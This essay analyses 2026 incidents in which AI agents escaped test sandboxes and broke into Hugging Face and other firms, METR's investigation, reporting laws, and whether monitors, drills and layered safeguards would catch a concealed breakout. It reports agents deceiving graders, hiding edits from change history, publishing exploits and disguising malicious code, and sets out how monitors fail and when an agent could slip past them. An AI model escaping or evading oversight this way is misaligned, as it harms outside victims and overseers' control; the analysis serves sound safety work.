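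Anthropic announced its changes on 31 August. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes halting external cyber evaluations and pausing its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In Fortune, Nolan (2026) describes this more broadly as a pause in training unreleased models and compares it with OpenAI's two-week pause in August.

According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, Anthropic is changing its containment, monitoring and models, and will resume testing. It is also moving 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. New rules for third-party testers seem especially important, since all three of its incidents involved an environment run by a partner. In July, Anthropic had already promised continuous monitoring of transcripts and stricter checks on its vendors. If a partner runs the machines, the contract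 should state who can stop a run and how quickly each side must tell the other.

### Outside investigations

A developer that investigates its own incident has an interest in the result. METR and Redwood Research therefore provided a valuable check on OpenAI, although OpenAI set the terms. On 29 July, METR agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, mainly about what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they worked together. The agreement did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards and response were, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

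On 28 July, the day before the agreement, METR published a proposal for much more thorough investigations. The table compares that proposal, as The Decoder summarises it, with what METR got at OpenAI.

| | Full investigation, as METR proposed | METR's access at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Possibly weeks or months | Six days, over three visits |
| Models | Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the experimental model behind most of the attack |
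| Records | Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, but none from the break-in of 19 July |
| Staff | Interviews | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Training | Search the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI paid METR nothing, but supplied the roughly $400,000 in credits for running its models. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning in the public version of the report, while the private version had more than 100. METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. METR also admits that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators affected some of its editing decisions, but it stands by its findings.

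Critics objected mostly to the investigation's scope. In The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, Redwood's chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, argues that the investigation didn't cover the break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, which was probably more important for judging the incident's severity. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, points out that outside experts inspect nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have secrets to protect.

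OpenAI replied that it had invited the researchers in and supported publication, that the collaboration set an important precedent, and that it would use what it had learned to support future investigations better. This reply has some merit. OpenAI twice invited the team back and gave it more data when the team found gaps, and much of what the public knows about the agents' reasoning comes from the investigation. The Indian Express slightly overstates one restriction when it describes the scope as a single week. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later.

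But the extra visits also show that the original two days were inadequate. Ajeya Cotra of METR told the newspaper that the team's view of the incident changed "in big ways" over the six days, and that the team understood some important ideas only on the last day. No outside group has yet done a comparable check of OpenAI's account of what happened on 19 July and how the company responded.

Anthropic has offered METR somewhat better terms on paper. It said in July that the planned review would include all transcripts and the ability to run the relevant models. The review could also address a complaint from US Rep. Casar's office, which wrote in a follow-up letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's earlier reply suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

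### Which incidents must a developer report?

Three sets of rules deal specifically with incidents involving the most capable AI models. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers that sign it can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to be close to the Californian law, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

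| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to report | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | Critical safety incidents, a narrow category | Largely the same as in California |
| To whom | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
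| How fast | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred |
| Does it cover an unreleased model? | Probably not | Yes, if training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Probably, on the same basis |

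The European deadlines start when the developer learns that its model was involved. If the code covered the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI would have had until 25 July to file a first report. But as The Next Web explains, the duties under the AI Act apply once a model is on the market, and OpenAI never released the model that carried out most of the breach. GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market, and one agent using it ran code on a Hugging Face server, so OpenAI may have had to report that agent's actions. It would be strange if the duty to report an attack depended on which model carried it out.

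California's law doesn't have this gap, because its definition of a frontier model depends on how much computing went into training and not on release. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The problem is the definition of a critical safety incident, which covers only four things:

- access to, changes to or theft of a model's weights, without authorisation, that results in death or injury;
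- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning roughly more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit such deception.

A break-in at another company therefore doesn't by itself require a report under SB 53. Anthropic's agents broke into three organisations, but they hurt nobody and didn't deceive Anthropic, so the law probably didn't require a report. It probably doesn't cover the AISI incident either, since the deception there was aimed at members of the public.

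OpenAI's case is closer. Its agents broke out of their isolation, which ExploitGym was not designed to elicit. But most of the deception was aimed at an automated grader, and lawyers could dispute whether fooling a grader counts as deceiving the developer. The state keeps these reports out of its public records, so a developer could file one without the public knowing.

There is no general federal duty to report such incidents. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, complained to The Indian Express that reporting is "still voluntary", and wants to make it mandatory for incidents and containment failures. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, would go further and require companies to publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. Publishing full records could reveal working attacks and private data, so a confidential report to a regulator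 seems a better first step. A clearer trigger for reporting would be any unauthorised access by an AI model to a system outside its test, even if the model is unreleased and nobody was hurt.

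## Would these safeguards catch an agent that means to escape and hide it?

These safeguards would probably catch some such agents, but no developer has published a test that shows how many. The agents in the 2026 incidents made little effort to hide from people, and the published escape tests measure whether a model can get out of a sandbox, not whether anyone would notice. Simple calculations show how good and fast the safeguards would have to be, and regular drills could supply the missing numbers.

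### Why the 2026 incidents are weak evidence

OpenAI describes the agents that attacked Hugging Face as "highly explicit" in their chain of thought, even about their attempts at deception, and found little sign that they tried to thwart human reviewers. METR searched its transcripts three times for deception and similarly found that agents often thought about getting past automated security checks at both companies, but only rarely and weakly about avoiding detection by people.

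In the strongest examples METR found of agents hiding from people, the agents were hiding from Hugging Face and other victims. One agent described its malicious draft change to Hugging Face's source code as a temporary diagnostic. Another considered keeping a method off the message board, partly because wider use might lead someone to fix the flaw.

The agents were trying to fool the grader they expected to read their transcripts, and they seem to have given the staff little thought. Their openness may therefore be due to the situation as much as to the models. If they had expected a person to read the transcripts and disqualify them, they would have had the same reason to deceive that person. AISI's agents dealt with people directly, and one tried to deceive a software maintainer.

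METR's searches also don't rule out a small number of agents that hid well. Suppose that none of its 1,300 transcripts contained a serious attempt to hide from OpenAI's staff, and that its search would have found any such attempt. The true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.23 percent, or 46 of 20,000 agents. If the search would have found only half of the attempts, that figure doubles to about 92. Both estimates assume that the transcripts were typical, but METR chose them because the agents had used the message board, which an agent that wanted to stay hidden might have avoided.

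Evaluators also know only about the breakouts that somebody noticed. Suppose there are 100 breakouts, 10 of them concealed, and the safeguards catch 90 percent of the open ones and 10 percent of the concealed ones. The evaluators then learn of 81 open breakouts and one concealed breakout. Concealed breakouts make up about 1 percent of the cases they know about, although the true share is 10 percent. Half of the 18 breakouts that nobody noticed are concealed.

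Searching old records reduces this bias. When Anthropic searched its records, it found break-ins that nobody had noticed for months. But it was looking for signs that its model had reached the internet, and an agent trying to hide would leave fewer of those signs.

The incidents are somewhat reassuring. Hundreds of agents had the skill to break into a company and several days to do it, and METR saw no serious effort to deceive OpenAI's staff. This suggests that these models rarely hid their actions from people, at least when they expected only a machine to check their work. It is much weaker evidence about later models, or about agents that know people have started reading their reasoning.

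### A benchmark for escaping

SandboxEscapeBench, which AISI introduced in March 2026, is the most systematic test of the ability to escape. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) explains how it lets agents escape without putting the evaluator's own systems at risk. The agent's commands run in a container inside a virtual machine. The flag is in the virtual machine's file system, so the agent can read it only by getting out of the container. An agent that gets out is still inside the virtual machine, which has no known vulnerabilities.

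The benchmark has 18 tasks, each with a known weakness that the researchers planted. Some are configuration mistakes, such as giving a container too many privileges. Others are published flaws in the kernel or in the software that runs containers. The agent is told that it has to escape but not which weakness is present.

The researchers gave each model five attempts at each task. They first allowed 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then tested newer models with a limit of 100 million. The newer models' success rates below are calculated from the paper's failure counts, assuming 90 attempts per model.

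| Model | Token limit per attempt | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 67% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 84% |

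Mythos Preview solved every task at least once, including the hardest ones, which the earlier models never solved. Anthropic announced it less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5. One passage in the paper gives Opus 4.5 a success rate of 56 percent, but the improvement is large even by that figure. The higher token limit probably accounts for part of the gain, since models succeeded more often when they could use more tokens.

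When Marchand and colleagues told Opus 4.5 which weakness was present, its success on hard tasks roughly doubled. GPT-5 benefited much less once it had used more than about 100,000 tokens. An agent that learns about a weakness from other agents, as many did at OpenAI in July, might get a similar advantage.

These results show that a capable model can often escape from a container with a known weakness, but not that it could escape from a correctly configured, up-to-date container or from the virtual machine around it. Marchand and colleagues excluded attacks on the virtual machine. They recommend that developers treat an ordinary Docker container as insufficient by default, and cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that a virtual machine should be the bare minimum.

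The benchmark doesn't measure detection. The researchers assumed an environment with no active monitoring, intrusion detection or logging, and the agent didn't have to be stealthy. An escape therefore counts the same whether or not it would have set off alarms.

In the longer runs, agents sometimes crashed their own sandbox while trying to break out. These crashes accounted for all 14 of Mythos Preview's failures. For the other three new models, the sandbox became unresponsive in 47 to 65 percent of failures. Marchand and colleagues note that in a real deployment, a crash would attract attention and stop the agent from acting.

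An alert on crashes would therefore be a tripwire that is easy to set up, but it works only where crashes are rare. OpenAI's containers reset in waves in July for reasons that the agents could not work out. On the evening of 9 July, seven agents stopped running within five minutes, the most in any five-minute interval in the surrounding 16 hours. Just afterwards, another agent warned the board against an experiment that seemed to be ending runs. METR did not confirm that the experiment was the cause. Staff who were used to frequent resets could easily have dismissed such a cluster as another wave of them.

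### The Mythos Preview test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, published on 7 April, describes a different kind of test, run on an early version of the model. According to a summary by the newsletter writer kenhuangus, a simulated user told the model to try to escape from a secured sandbox and notify the researcher. The model escaped and got broad internet access. Futurism reports that the researcher learned of this from an unexpected email while in a park.

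Without being asked, the model then posted details of its exploit on several hard-to-find public websites. It had not escaped completely, because the sandbox was separate from the system that held its weights, and the model didn't show that it could reach that system or any other internal one.

This test shows more about ability than the benchmark does, because the model got out of the sandbox and reached the internet. But it is a single published case, and it shows little about detection, because the model announced its success, as instructed. The email surprised the researcher, which suggests that no alarm had reached them first, but somebody else at Anthropic may have been watching. The model's posts were also public, so anyone who found them could have raised the alarm.

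Futurism describes rare cases elsewhere in Anthropic's testing in which Mythos Preview tried to hide actions that it appeared to know were forbidden. In one, the model found a way to edit files without permission and then kept its edits out of the change history. Hiding such an edit is much easier than hiding a breakout from several independent monitors. Still, the case shows that a model can break a rule and then hide the evidence without being told to do either, so concealed breakouts are more than a theoretical concern.

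An evaluator could test detection by running the same escape tasks with the safeguards on and telling the agent that an escape counts as a failure if anyone notices it. The evaluator would then measure how often the agent escapes and how many of those escapes go unnoticed. If a model escapes in 76 of 90 attempts and the safeguards catch 70 of those escapes, it escapes undetected in 6 of 90 attempts, or about 7 percent. Evaluators could build on ControlArena, software released by AISI and Redwood Research for testing whether safeguards prevent unsafe actions by AI agents.

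### How much do several layers help?

Without such tests, one way to estimate the strength of a whole system is to combine estimates for its parts. Suppose that a chain-of-thought monitor catches 80 percent of attempts, network alerts catch 60 percent and decoys catch 50 percent. These figures are invented. If the three safeguards fail independently, the share of attempts that all of them miss is

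(1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.04

or 4 percent, which is much better than even the best single safeguard.

The calculation breaks down if one failure can disable all three. Suppose that all the alerts pass through the same server, and that in a fifth of attempts the agent takes over this server before anyone notices. All three safeguards then fail in those attempts and work as before in the rest, so the share missed is

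0.2 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.232

or about 23 percent. Most of the misses now come from the shared weakness, so adding another safeguard that depends on the same server hardly helps.

| Setup | Attempts missed |
|---|---|
| Three independent safeguards | 4% |
| One compromise disables all three in a fifth of attempts | 23% |
| The same, plus a fourth safeguard that catches half of attempts but depends on the same server | 22% |
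| The same, but the fourth safeguard doesn't depend on that server | 12% |
| The original three, with the shared compromise in only one attempt in 20 | 9% |

OpenAI's agents came close to this kind of shared failure on 19 July, when they read secrets that included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI now warns that a model may attack the controls, and it is adding layers of network isolation both at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster. It also wants to prevent a compromised service from changing its own network limits.

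Safeguards can also fail together even when no component is broken. Suppose half of all attempts are crude and half are careful. The three safeguards catch 95, 90 and 80 percent of the crude attempts, but only 65, 30 and 20 percent of the careful ones. The averages are still 80, 60 and 50 percent, yet together the safeguards miss about 10 percent of all attempts and about 20 percent of the careful ones. A concealed breakout is careful by definition, so an average catch rate overstates the chance of catching one.

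Even perfect alerts depend on the people who receive them. If the three independent safeguards miss 4 percent of attempts and staff dismiss one in ten real alerts, about 14 percent of attempts succeed.

### Detection as a race

Catching an agent is useful only if it happens before the agent does serious harm. Let D be the time until somebody detects the breakout, R the time from detection until the agent stops, and T the time until the harm occurs. The safeguards succeed if

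D + R < T

According to OpenAI's timeline, agents regained internet access at 00:06 UTC on 8 July and first got data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on 11 July, so T was about 77 hours. The alert that led to containment came at 12:03 on 19 July, more than 11 days after the agents regained access. Responders began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later. To protect Hugging Face's data, OpenAI would have had to detect the agents and stop the runs between three and four times as fast.

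The time available depends on which harm the evaluator wants to prevent. The table's middle column assumes that staff stop the agents within one hour of detection, which is OpenAI's current target for its most serious alerts. The last column assumes that they take five and a half hours, as OpenAI did on 19 July.

| Harm | Time after regaining internet access | Latest useful detection, with a one-hour response | Latest useful detection, with the response time of 19 July |
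|---|---|---|---|
| Agents start a new message board | 16 hours | 15 hours | 10 hours |
| Agents run commands in the system that a Modal customer rented | 32 hours | 31 hours | 27 hours |
| Agents get data from Hugging Face's servers | 77 hours | 76 hours | 71 hours |
| Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers | 88 hours | 87 hours | 82 hours |

Daily reviews of the network records might have been fast enough to protect Hugging Face. If responding took one hour, at least three reviews would have come early enough to stop any data from leaking. If each review had an independent 50 percent chance of noticing the agents, the chance that three reviews would all miss them was 12.5 percent. The Modal customer would have had less protection, because only one daily review was certain to fall within its 31 hours. A weekly review would have had only about a 45 percent chance of happening in time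 to protect even Hugging Face.

These figures are reassuring about July but not about a concealed breakout. OpenAI's agents took three days partly because they didn't know where to find what they were looking for, so an agent with a definite target could move much faster. In SandboxEscapeBench, most successful escapes took fewer than 25 messages. If each message took a minute, the agent would be out of its container in less than half an hour, within the one-hour limit. It might still need time to reach the internet, but it could already try to interfere with the sensors around it.

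An agent that means to hide can also choose when to act. It might leave the sandbox late on a Saturday and do nothing suspicious until it was ready, leaving less time between the first clear warning and the harm. Faster detection therefore only partly solves the problem, but the evaluator can also make T longer by removing credentials, blocking indirect routes to the internet and holding irreversible actions until someone approves them. If the agents had taken a day longer to reach Hugging Face, each safeguard would have had that extra time to detect them.

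### Measuring the safeguards with drills

An evaluator can learn more about its safeguards by testing them than by estimating how well they work. The simplest test is a planted violation, a harmless action that should raise an alert. For example, a script might use a decoy credential or try to contact a forbidden address during an ordinary run. The evaluator then checks whether the alert arrives and how quickly.

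Unlike a planted violation, an unannounced drill tests the staff as well as the equipment. The on-call staff receive the alert without knowing it is a drill, and the drill continues until they stop the run. A few senior people know about the drill so they can step in before anyone shuts down an important service or warns an outside company about a break-in that never happened. The drill counts as a miss if the staff stop the run too late, even if an alert appeared. By that standard, OpenAI would have missed the port sweep of 27 June, although its monitoring tool detected it.

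The number of drills limits how low a miss rate they can demonstrate. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of getting through n independent drills without a miss is (1 − m)ⁿ. For 60 drills, that chance falls to 5 percent when m is 4.9 percent. An evaluator with no misses in 60 drills can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the miss rate is below about 5 percent. With one miss in 60, the limit rises to about 7.7 percent. Showing with the same confidence that the miss rate is below the 4 percent calculated for three independent safeguards would take 74 drills without a miss.

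This result applies only to the kinds of attempt that the evaluator rehearsed, so it doesn't cover kinds that nobody thought of. Sixty rehearsals of the same port sweep would show only that staff respond well to port sweeps. If the evaluator rehearses six kinds of attempt ten times each, with no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is still about 5 percent for that mixture, but it is about 26 percent for any one kind.

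Scripts also don't try to hide. To test for concealed breakouts, the evaluator needs a red team of people or models that try to defeat the safeguards inside a nested sandbox like the one in SandboxEscapeBench. Red teams have generally found that a monitor catches fewer attacks when the attacker knows about it and adapts. A model told to hide may behave differently from one that hides for its own reasons, but its results are still a better guide than a script's.

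Drills can also reveal shared failures that separate tests would miss. An evaluator that tests its monitor, network alerts and decoys separately could find that they catch 80, 60 and 50 percent of attempts and, assuming they fail independently, wrongly conclude that only 4 percent get through. If the whole system really misses 23 percent, there is about a 93 percent chance of at least one miss in the first ten full drills. But the drills can reveal the shared failure only if they include attempts to disable the component that the safeguards share.

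The evaluator also has to keep repeating the drills. OpenAI points out that security gaps often appear by accident, through human error or several unrelated changes that are harmless on their own. If somebody rebuilds the alert system in October, earlier drills are weak evidence about the new one. Sixty drills a year is about one every six days. The automated attacks that OpenAI plans to run on its own systems could make frequent drills easier to run, and the company could publish the number of attempts, misses and delays.

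### Are the safeguards good enough?

OpenAI has a good case that its broader monitoring would have caught the agents in July. Hundreds of them wrote openly about their plans, they took more than three days to get data from Hugging Face, and one early warning would have been enough if it had led somebody to stop the runs.

But the same facts make July an easy test. A single agent that wrote little and had a definite target would give a monitor fewer chances and less time to catch it. Even if OpenAI's claim is true, it may be weak evidence about such an agent.

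The best evidence that oversight is getting harder comes from METR's investigation of the July incident. Ryan Greenblatt and Ajeya Cotra, who carried it out with their colleague Hjalmar Wijk, write that a similar investigation in the same time would have been "completely infeasible" without help from AI, but that the AI agents they relied on had much worse judgement than human researchers. One of these agents reviewed the malicious draft change to Hugging Face's source code and did not clearly explain that the change was deceptive. A second agent then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

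METR found no evidence that either agent was lying. But a reviewer that gives weight to other attackers' approval can miss deception even if it has no intention to deceive. The same weakness in a live monitor could let a concealed breakout through. Using more AI to read the growing volume of transcripts lets people cover more of them, but it also makes them rely more on the kind of system they are trying to oversee.

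A live monitor usually has a narrower job than METR's analysis agents, though, and METR thinks better instructions could have partly fixed many of those agents' mistakes. Evaluators can also use safeguards that don't depend on a model's judgement, such as network blocks and decoy credentials. The warning is most serious for violations that look innocent to anyone who doesn't understand the agent's purpose. The shorter reasoning of newer models makes these even harder to catch.

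Others may conclude that evaluators should postpone these tests until containment is better. The strongest argument for this is that the harm falls on outsiders who never agreed to take part. After OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, the earliest runs in METR's data began around 21:00 UTC, and agents were on the internet about three hours later. A delay of a few weeks would have slowed OpenAI's work somewhat and might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. An evaluator can't tell those outsiders how much risk it is imposing on them unless it knows how often its safeguards miss an escape.

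But postponing the tests does not stop the developer from training or using the model, and OpenAI's trouble began in training. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour review that Anthropic held before wider internal use of the model as an agent. Anthropic acknowledged that the most concerning behaviours emerged only later, when its staff were using the model under monitoring. The institute concludes that tests before deployment are still necessary but can't be the main control. A developer that skipped the tests but kept using the model internally would face the same danger and know less about it.

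The case for waiting is therefore strongest when a test gives a highly capable agent any route to the internet, even an indirect one. Such a test should wait until the evaluator has run drills on that setup and has someone ready to stop it. The same conditions should apply to training and internal use, because the agents are no less capable there. An evaluator can reasonably go ahead with an exercise that needs no outside connection if it runs on a virtual machine that can reach only the target.

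OpenAI has moved some way towards this by using technical controls that now block high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, directly or through another service. But it makes an exception for a service that supplies stored copies of web pages for specific tasks. In May, agents misused a similar service to set up a relay on Hugging Face, so this exception would be a good place to start the drills.
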